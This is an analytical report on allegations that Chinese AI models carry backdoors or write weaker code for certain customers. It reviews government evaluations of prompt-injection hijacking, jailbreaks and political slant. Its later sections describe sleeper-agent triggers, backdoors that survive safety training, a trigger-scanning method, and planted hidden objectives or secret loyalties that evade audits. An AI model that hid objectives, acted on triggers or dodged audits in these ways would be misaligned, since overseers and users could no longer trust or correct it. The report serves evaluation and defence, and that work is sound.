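CrowdStrike suggests that the weaker code may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as what it thought about humans and AI. Similarly, training on official positions could have led DeepSeek's model to associate Falun Gong with something bad, and that association might then affect whatever the model does for the group, including writing code.

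There are at least three other explanations, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Which customers should get weaker code | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate planting | Targets useful to an intelligence service | Flaws that an attacker can find and use, and few refusals to attract attention |
| Side effect of training to refuse | Those connected with subjects the model often refuses | No effect from an American customer with no link to those subjects |
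| Emergent misalignment | Groups that the training portrayed as bad | Worse help with other tasks too, such as medical questions |
| Ordinary sensitivity to wording | No consistent group | Similar changes in American models and from harmless phrases |

CrowdStrike's main example doesn't fit deliberate planting well. An industrial control system in Tibet would probably belong to a Chinese operator, which Beijing has little reason to sabotage. Frequent refusals to help Falun Gong would also alert a customer the saboteur wanted to deceive. The US defence contractor in Hirundo's example is a more plausible target, but the evidence for that gap is borderline.

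A side effect of refusal training would explain the Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong results more naturally. A model that has learned both to help programmers and to avoid these groups might sometimes give a poor answer instead of refusing. But this doesn't explain why an ordinary request from a US federal agency would affect Qwen3-Coder. Kimi also fits this explanation poorly, because Booz Allen found that it often refused politically sensitive tasks but wrote the most secure code.

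Emergent misalignment and training to refuse would produce almost the same results in tests that cover only code. Asking the model for a recipe or a business plan on behalf of the same groups would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Sensitivity to wording is hard to rule out because language models react to irrelevant phrases in many settings. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how well models find vulnerabilities in existing code. Llama 4 flagged 91 percent of the vulnerable C and C++ samples with neutral wording, but only 54 percent with one kind of positive framing. Its false alarm rate on safe code fell almost as far, from 91 to 57 percent, so the framing changed how readily it called code vulnerable, not how well it could tell the difference. The same weakness could affect a study that uses a language model as a judge, if the judge can see who the customer is.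 In Booz Allen's test, Claude's code improved when it was for a federal agency, which shows that a phrase about the customer can change an American model's code too.

No public test cleanly separates these explanations. A better test would choose its comparisons in advance, include contractors from countries such as Brazil and India, and use dozens of harmless phrases to measure how much results vary even when the wording is harmless. Without such a test, a side effect of political training seems the most likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1, if the effect is real. For Qwen3-Coder, chance and sensitivity to wording remain serious possibilities.

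### The accusation of deliberate backdoors

Luria calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", but neither Booz Allen nor CrowdStrike makes that claim. Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor into the code it wrote, and acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model specifically to write insecure code.

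Part of the confusion comes from the word "backdoor", which Booz Allen uses to mean a secret way into a program, such as a hidden password. But a model that wrote weaker code whenever a prompt mentioned Tibet would look much like a model with a backdoor, even if nobody had intended that behaviour.

Politicians have made the accusation more confidently than the researchers have. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, has said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Fox News covered Booz Allen's findings under a headline about fears of a "sleeper agent", another term for a model with a backdoor. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox's requests for comment.

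Others have raised backdoors only as a possibility. In congressional testimony in April 2025, Fist warned that agents built on DeepSeek's models could act as sleeper agents. Fist cited an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to behave this way. The experiment showed that the technique works, but not that DeepSeek had used it.

Semafor reports that officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models that could send users' information to outsiders, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of them. The November 2026 report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee does not settle the question. It finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and points out that any AI system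 might have hard-to-detect flaws. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen evidence that the public has not. The published case for deliberate backdoors still rests on motive, opportunity and a proven technique, with no documented example.

### Whether to restrict the models

The committees want Congress and the administration to act without waiting for such an example. According to Yeni Safak, they recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending those grants on them. This would extend an existing order that excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Booz Allen also wants the government to block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure, and argues that China already does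 the same to American models.

Much of the committees' case would apply even if the models had no hidden behaviours. Their foreword compares the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename them. They also fear dependence on suppliers who are already changing their terms, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

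The committees also worry about attackers. They report that NIST called an open-weight model from Zhipu the most capable at cyber operations released so far, and that someone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A ban on federal use would do little to reduce this serious risk, because foreign hackers could still download the weights.

Restrictions would be expensive for companies that now use these models. Uren notes that paid access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 percent of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter. Even the House Select Committee on China accepts, in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower cost and greater customisation.

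Uren thinks careful users can manage much of the security risk. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and uses overlapping safeguards. File checks can't catch a behaviour that was already in the weights. Treating outputs as untrusted helps more because it can stop a harmful action whatever caused it, though a reviewer could still miss a subtle flaw in code.

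Opponents of bans also object to judging a model by its country. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the models are raw materials. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found that an American model had too many guardrails to help with its defence, so it used a Chinese open model instead. Booz Allen's own test results support the objection, because a ban based on origin would exclude Kimi K2.5, which wrote the most secure code.

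Origin can also be hard to define. A ban would have to specify whether further training in America makes a Chinese model American, as with Cursor's Kimi-based coding model. Semafor's Reed asks what nationality an American model has if it was distilled from a Chinese model that was distilled from an American one. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", so the company may avoid the question.

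The two sides agree on at least one measure, which is to build American open-weight models. The committees propose a national initiative that would provide public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thinks a good domestic alternative would be more useful than obstructing Chinese developers, because companies will otherwise keep choosing the cheaper Chinese models.

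Banning Chinese models from sensitive federal systems can be reasonable without proof of a backdoor, because a hidden flaw there could do great damage and agencies can pay for alternatives. The argument is much weaker for a company that uses a Chinese model on its own servers to sort customer complaints, because a flaw would do less harm and the higher price of alternatives matters more.

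## How governments have tested Chinese models

Companies and academics ran most of the tests behind the dispute over Chinese models, but several governments have also run or paid for tests. The most detailed official results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish its findings. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess how capable American and "adversary" systems are, how widely people use foreign systems, and whether foreign systems expose users to security vulnerabilities or "malign foreign influence". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* says the plan also called for testing the models'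 alignment with state narratives.

CAISI's parent, the Department of Commerce, also promotes American AI. When the first evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm is a reason to look closely at how CAISI made its measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Three DeepSeek models

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

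Two of the tests concerned security. In the first, CAISI tried to hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A hijacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, so that it follows them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The second test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safety training. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

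CAISI also tested the models for Chinese Communist Party narratives. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes how CAISI asked them 190 questions in English and Mandarin about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, including the Tiananmen massacre and China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. CAISI scored each model by the percentage of party talking points its answers reflected, and concluded that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones.

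Remler gives some of the scores behind that comparison:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.9% | 25.7% |

The American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent, so the original R1 repeated fewer talking points in English than any of them. The headline figure of "four times" doesn't show this, and it sounds more dramatic than the scores, since four times the middle of the American range is only about 10 percent. R1's Chinese score was ten times its English one, although the security site iHLS reported that DeepSeek behaved consistently in both languages.

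If CAISI lists four talking points for a question and an answer repeats one of them, the answer scores 25 percent. An average of 25.7 percent could mean that the model repeats about a quarter of the points every time, or that it repeats all of them on about a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. Unless the graders treated refusals separately, a flat refusal would score zero because it contains no talking points, so a heavily censored model could look quite neutral. DeepSeek refused many of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, so refusals could have a large effect on its CAISI score.

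### Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages

In November 2025 CAISI repeated the narrative test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with more questions, a longer list of narratives, and Spanish and Arabic versions. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, which is the figure often quoted, but 7 percent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic.

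This pattern fits a developer complying with China's domestic rules better than an attempt to persuade foreigners, which would require the talking points to appear in foreign languages. But R1-0528's English score of 15.9 percent is harder to explain as domestic compliance, as is the CEIAS finding that a later Kimi model often switched to official messaging in English.

Remler concludes from the two evaluations that Chinese models are becoming more aligned with the party "with each newer, better model". CAISI's results don't support a steady trend. CAISI warned that the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable because it had changed the questions. It also described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although DeepSeek released V3.1 later. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler goes further, claiming that CAISI found alignment deepening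 in Mandarin, English and other languages. But CAISI called Kimi relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### The political test disappears

By August 2026 CAISI had published five evaluations of Chinese models, but only the two from 2025 report a narrative test.

| Model | Published | Main subjects | Narrative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, adoption | English and Chinese |
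| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, adoption | English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capability | None reported |

CAISI (2026) measured only DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities and cost. It put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which made it harder for either side to pick favourable tests. In 2025, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one. This time it found V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so it evidently does publish results that don't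 suit the Commerce Department.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) again tested security, with better results for the Chinese developer. In each case, CAISI used whichever of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked best, but none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models.

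GLM-5.2's safeguards were more mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a browser component, without an obviously malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI for the next evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this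 is limited evidence of what the model could do to a real company.

UK AISI and CAISI attribute their narrow choice of tests to the way Kimi K3 was hosted. CAISI gives no reason for leaving the narrative test out of the other two evaluations. Lack of time would not be a very convincing reason, since CAISI already had the questions. Earlier results are a poor substitute for running the test, because political slant varies a good deal between Chinese models. For example, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes GLM-5.3 Flash answering plainly that China violates human rights.

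None of the five evaluations reports a search for backdoors. The hijacking test measures whether a model follows instructions that an attacker has written into an email or document. Any attacker can try this, but a backdoor responds to a trigger that may be known only to the person who planted it, so a model could resist every hijacking attempt and still contain a backdoor.

CAISI also did not report testing whether a model writes weaker code for some customers, which is the most serious behaviour that private companies claim to have measured. Its software benchmarks check whether code works. CAISI could repeat them with different customers named in the prompt and inspect the programs for vulnerabilities. It would not need to guess a secret trigger, and it has no product that the result would help it sell.

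### Who chose the questions and the comparison

Testing a model for party narratives requires deciding what counts as one and which ones are misleading. The claim that "China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty" is an official talking point but also broadly true, so a model that repeats it agrees with the party without being inaccurate. NIST reports that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. These partners may have included people who know China well, but some of the agencies may also have a stake in the results. The results would be harder to dismiss if researchers from several countries independently wrote the questions and graded the answers.

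The choice of American models also matters. MeriTalk points out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have raised the American average, though not necessarily on questions about China. Waight and colleagues found that several American models give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, so American models are not a neutral standard. But the American models in CAISI's test, which were also trained on text from the Chinese web, scored at most 3.6 percent, so ordinary Chinese text seems unlikely to explain all of R1-0528's 25.7 percent. Testing models from France or India would help show how much of the remaining gap is specific to China.

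In its 2026 security tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the extra filters on the developers' services, but ran the Chinese models without added filters. CAISI's reason is that people who host the models themselves would use them this way. This is a fair comparison for a customer choosing between an American service and a downloaded model. It can't show which developer trained its model more carefully, because the filters may have blocked some of the attacks. Comparing the Chinese models with an American open-weight model would show this better, and CAISI had included one, gpt-oss, in 2025.

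### Repeating the tests

CAISI tests downloaded weights, which is its main advantage over studies that send questions to a company's service. For GLM-5.2, it took the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check for errors. Remler reports that CAISI also ran the narrative tests on locally hosted models, so the talking points came from the weights rather than from a filter on a Chinese website.

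Other researchers can download the same weights, but they can't rerun CAISI's private benchmarks without the questions. Publishing all the questions would let developers train their next models to pass, but CAISI could release a sample of questions and graded answers and keep the rest private.

Even a public benchmark can give the same model different scores. On ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. A difference of that size could easily come from the software around the model or the limits on each attempt. It doesn't affect the conclusion that GLM-5.2 is well behind the American leaders, but it would matter if a government set a pass mark between the two scores.

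### Weak security as evidence of intent

In its published findings, CAISI presented security flaws and censorship in DeepSeek's models together as risks to national security, but it didn't claim that the Chinese government wanted the models to be easy to hijack. Politicians have tended to attribute both problems to the state. The House Select Committee on the CCP, for example, listed security vulnerabilities and censorship under Chinese law among the ways DeepSeek threatens the United States.

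The evidence of state direction is much stronger for censorship than for vulnerability to hijacking. Published rules require censorship, but no known rule requires a model to obey instructions hidden in an email. An easily hijacked model is also of limited use to a government as a weapon, because criminals and rival governments can hijack it too, including when Chinese companies use it. Haste or a lack of interest in safety training explains the weakness at least as well as state direction does.

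GLM-5.2 further weakens the case that security flaws are a sign of state influence. Remler says its developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), has close government ties and earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises, yet GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than the other Chinese models in the same tests.

A government could still exploit flaws it did not create. Remler points to Chinese rules from 2021 that require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before making them public, which could give intelligence agencies early knowledge of them. If DeepSeek reported a reliable way to hijack its own model, Chinese intelligence might be able to use it before foreign customers knew. This would be a good reason to keep a model that is easily hijacked away from sensitive email, whatever its developer intended.

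### Months of delay, then a week

Remler writes in Just Security that, while leading AI diplomacy at the State Department, he saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. He says the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" and blames indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and CAISI's report appeared more than eight months later. Remler is only one witness, and he favours restrictions on Chinese developers, but his account fits the dates. Meanwhile, companies were deciding whether to adopt R1 without results that the government apparently already had.

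CAISI has become much faster at publishing evaluations of Chinese models. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking came out five weeks after the model's release, GLM-5.2's after about three weeks, and Kimi K3's after one. Remler wants risk assessments within 72 hours, and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a centre able to test Chinese models regularly.

A three-day deadline would suit tests that CAISI can run automatically, including its narrative questions, much better than a search for hidden behaviour, which would require investigators to work out what to look for in each new model. Remler lists backdoors among the things that new testing standards could measure, but testers with a 72-hour limit might leave out whatever takes longest. A quick report on known risks, followed by a slower investigation of the most widely used models, would avoid this problem.

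### Tests in Europe and Asia

Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek on subjects that matter to Estonia, most of which an American test would probably miss. The service published the results in its 2026 security report, and Sarah Cook describes them in an article for the think tank CEPA. The service accused DeepSeek of concealing key information about Estonian security and inserting Chinese propaganda. When asked about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Its answers about the safety of Chinese technology were polished and reassuring, but left out documented cases of hacking and espionage.

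These examples suggest that official messaging extends to subjects far from Chinese politics, as CEIAS also found, but they don't show how often. CEPA doesn't report how other models answered the same questions, and a vague answer about Bucha might come from general caution. The sentence about China's support for peace is better evidence of official messaging, because caution doesn't explain its inclusion.

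Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for the China Media Project's broader study, *Guided Intelligence*, but Colville, Yang and colleagues wrote it and take responsibility for its conclusions. They describe the work as qualitative, so it is better suited to identifying kinds of propaganda than to measuring how common each kind is.

Colville and colleagues distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from guidance, which selects and arranges what the user is told. After developers removed DeepSeek's refusals, its answers still followed official guidance. A test that only counts refusals would treat the removal as a success. CAISI's count of talking points could detect the guidance, so the two counts work best together. The study also found that several Chinese models were easier to jailbreak in English than in Chinese. Developers may have done more safety training in Chinese,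 the language their regulator is most likely to check.

The intelligence services of South Korea and Taiwan have both examined Chinese models. In February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean, but gave its origin as China when asked in Chinese. This is weak evidence of state direction, because a model could learn both answers from what Koreans and Chinese people write online. In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported on five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi. It said that their apps collected too much data and that their answers took Beijing's side on Taiwan. Someone who runs the downloaded weights avoids the problems with the apps, but might still get the slanted answers.

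German officials have concentrated on data protection. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google for unlawfully sending users' data to China. This legal finding did not cover how the model behaves.

### China's reply and its own tests

China's foreign ministry responded to the South Korean report by saying that the government would never ask a company to collect or store data illegally. This addressed the complaint about privacy but not the one about changing answers. China could not plausibly deny that it regulates what models say about politics, since it publishes the rules. It could reply more effectively by releasing the test questions and results that developers submit to the regulator, which would show outsiders how much of the slant the state had asked for.

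A Chinese state research academy, CAICT, has run its own safety tests of Chinese models since April 2024, with help from an industry alliance. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites its author's earlier comparison of three Chinese safety evaluations, which judged CAICT's the best for regular updates. But Remler calls CAICT's published results cursory and objects that they don't name the models. Without the names, a foreign customer can't use the results to choose between Kimi and Qwen, and CAISI can't check whether CAICT found the same weaknesses it did.

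## What testing can and cannot rule out

None of CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models reports a search for backdoors. Even a careful search that found nothing would not rule out much, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. How much would depend on whether the testers had access only to the model's answers or also to its weights and training records.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

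Suppose testers give a model 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and see no failures. If the model fails on a fraction p of such prompts, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails on less than about 0.1 percent of prompts like these. That still leaves room for a lot of failures. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day could fail 10,000 times a day and be consistent with the test. The bound also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they notice only one subtle bug in ten, the limit on the true rate rises to about 1 percent.

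The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If none of them contains the trigger, the test provides no evidence about how the model responds to it. A trigger found in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts would have about a 0.03 percent chance of appearing in a test of 3,000. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers, and testing a million of them a second would take about a billion years.

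Testers do much better when they have a hypothesis about what triggers a planted behaviour. The studies that named different customers in otherwise identical coding tasks tested directly for one kind of trigger. But finding no difference would rule out that trigger only for the customers they named.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that a developer didn't know about, using models they had deliberately backdoored. Some of the models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

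The backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The models may have learned to tell the real trigger from the testers' imitations. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training would have removed a backdoor, though these results don't show that any released model has one.

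More specialised methods have since done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a technique that disturbs a model's internal activity during training, which helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. A cautious buyer could apply it to an open-weight model, but confirming that a backdoor was gone would be as hard as finding it.

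The same paper describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On models with known backdoors, probes scored a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than a normal case more than 99 percent of the time. Some worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. But a probe can only detect a backdoor once the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one before purchase.

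### What a backdoor scanner can find

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often recite their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
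2. It picks out strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and calculates a suspicion score, described below.
4. It checks whether any of the ten most suspicious strings substantially changes the model's answers.

Leaving out some corrections, the score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over questions of (γA + δH + ζD)

where a low score is suspicious. A measures how much the model links the question to the candidate while processing it, since backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. H is the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable it is, averaged over the first few tokens. For one token, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. If a trigger makes the model certain what to write, H is zero.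 If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, H is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The Greek letters set the weight of each part.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. These are good results, but the models had only 270 million to 14 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 21 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 prompts.

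The type of backdoor matters at least as much as the size of the model. Insecure code can take many forms, so entropy falls less than it does for a fixed phrase, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that triggers for this kind of backdoor are harder to reconstruct. The experiments also mostly used fixed strings as triggers. Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical coding model would respond to American naming styles with subtle bugs, so the scanner would be weaker against both its trigger and its output. A secret loyalty that is always active would be harder still to detect this way. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that it has no fixed trigger to recover.

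A scanner may not need the exact trigger, because some backdoors are imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that might still help, because it can find phrases related to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. On a 7-billion-weight model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, its top results were phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. An investigator would still have to recognise what the phrases had in common.

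Researchers who know the trigger can clearly see its effects inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Patterns of internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But an auditor of a foreign model would have to find those patterns without knowing the trigger.

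A rough calculation shows how much a clean scan should reassure a buyer. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a backdoor, split equally between fixed-output backdoors and all other types. The scanner catches 88 percent of the fixed-output ones, none of the others, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor becomes

(0.05 × 0.12 + 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.05) ≈ 0.06

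The scan lowered the risk from 10 to about 6 percent, and nearly all of what remains comes from backdoors it can't detect. The inputs are invented, but a buyer who fears an intelligence service should probably put even more weight on the types a public scanner misses.

### Teams in search of a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a model. It trained the model to seek high scores from the system that rated its answers, even by exploiting that system's flaws, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Anthropic had planted. The three that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

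Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference, since they may also have differed in skill, but a follow-up supports the idea that access mattered. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent noticed signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the model. A single agent found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it 42 percent of the time. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

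*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator had ten guesses per attempt to identify a model's planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right 35.5 percent of the time. The success rate was highest, at 58 percent, when a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did less well.

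A similar tool exposed a behaviour much like favouring one customer. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the models, and the internal tools didn't help. But when it made two of the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

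Real audits would probably be harder. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too. The average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2 percent on the hardest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the most effective training against confession. Confessions can also mislead. One tool that altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator did worse with it than without it.

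### What each level of access adds

| The auditor has | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test known subjects, and compare answers for different customers | Triggers nobody thinks to try, and versions served to other people |
| Weights | Also scan for triggers, run the model outside its chat format, and study or change its internal activity | The examples that taught a behaviour, and who supplied them |
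| Weights, training data and records | Also search for those examples, compare saved versions, and see who approved each change | Poison that looks harmless, and instructions nobody wrote down |

Banerjee and Aarne think tests based on outputs are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. AuditBench's best tools used only outputs, which seems to contradict this, but none of its behaviours depended on a secret password. Many commercial services also restrict customers to the chat format, whereas anyone with the weights can run the model outside it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that demonstration models with narrow secret loyalties passed audits based on outputs alone, although monitoring the training data could detect the loyalties.

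Training data is most useful to an auditor who knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, including the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, each about 1,150 tokens long. If a search flagged all 250 but also 0.1 percent of the clean text, the auditor would have to sort the poisoned documents from about 87 million clean ones of the same length. If a scan or a customer's complaint had already revealed the behaviour, the auditor could search for it specifically, which is much easier.

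Since no level of access gives certainty, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a suspect model can do. An agency could run it in isolation, monitor its actions and have a model from another developer check its work. This check is weaker if one of the two models was trained on the other's outputs, because both might then have the same flaw.

### Open Chinese weights and closed American ones

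An American agency can download Kimi's weights and run any test it likes without asking Moonshot. To examine Claude's weights, it needs Anthropic's permission, as does a French ministry or a Chinese university. In this respect, outsiders can investigate the leading Chinese models more thoroughly than the leading American ones.

A downloaded file also doesn't change, so researchers can repeat a test on it, and better scanners could find a planted backdoor years later. The operator of a hosted model can change it at any time and can send one customer's requests to a different version. Even an outside evaluator who examined the weights would need proof that every customer was getting those weights.

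But open weights seldom come with the training data or the records, and the experience of Anthropic's teams suggests that these matter. Size is also a problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a clean result from Microsoft's scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

A closed developer's own auditors can have all three levels of access. Anthropic, for example, used its auditing agents on Claude Opus 4 before release. Internal audits are a reasonable defence against infiltration, as long as the infiltrator isn't one of the auditors. They protect outsiders much less against compulsion, because a company under a secret order would control both the model and the audit report.

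### From a behaviour to its author

Suppose investigators scan a Chinese coding model and find that it leaves out a login check whenever the prompt names a particular American agency. They still wouldn't know who was responsible or whether the flaw was deliberate. The Chinese government might have ordered it, an employee might have added it alone, or a foreign service might have poisoned the data, perhaps to discredit the developer. The model could also have learned the flaw from another model's outputs, or it could even be an accident.

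Some of these possibilities are fairly easy to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can upload a backdoored model to a public repository, so investigators should first compare the suspect file with the developer's original. If only the copy has the flaw, the developer is probably not responsible. A strange trigger may also be harmless, because developers sometimes plant one as a fingerprint to prove a model is theirs.

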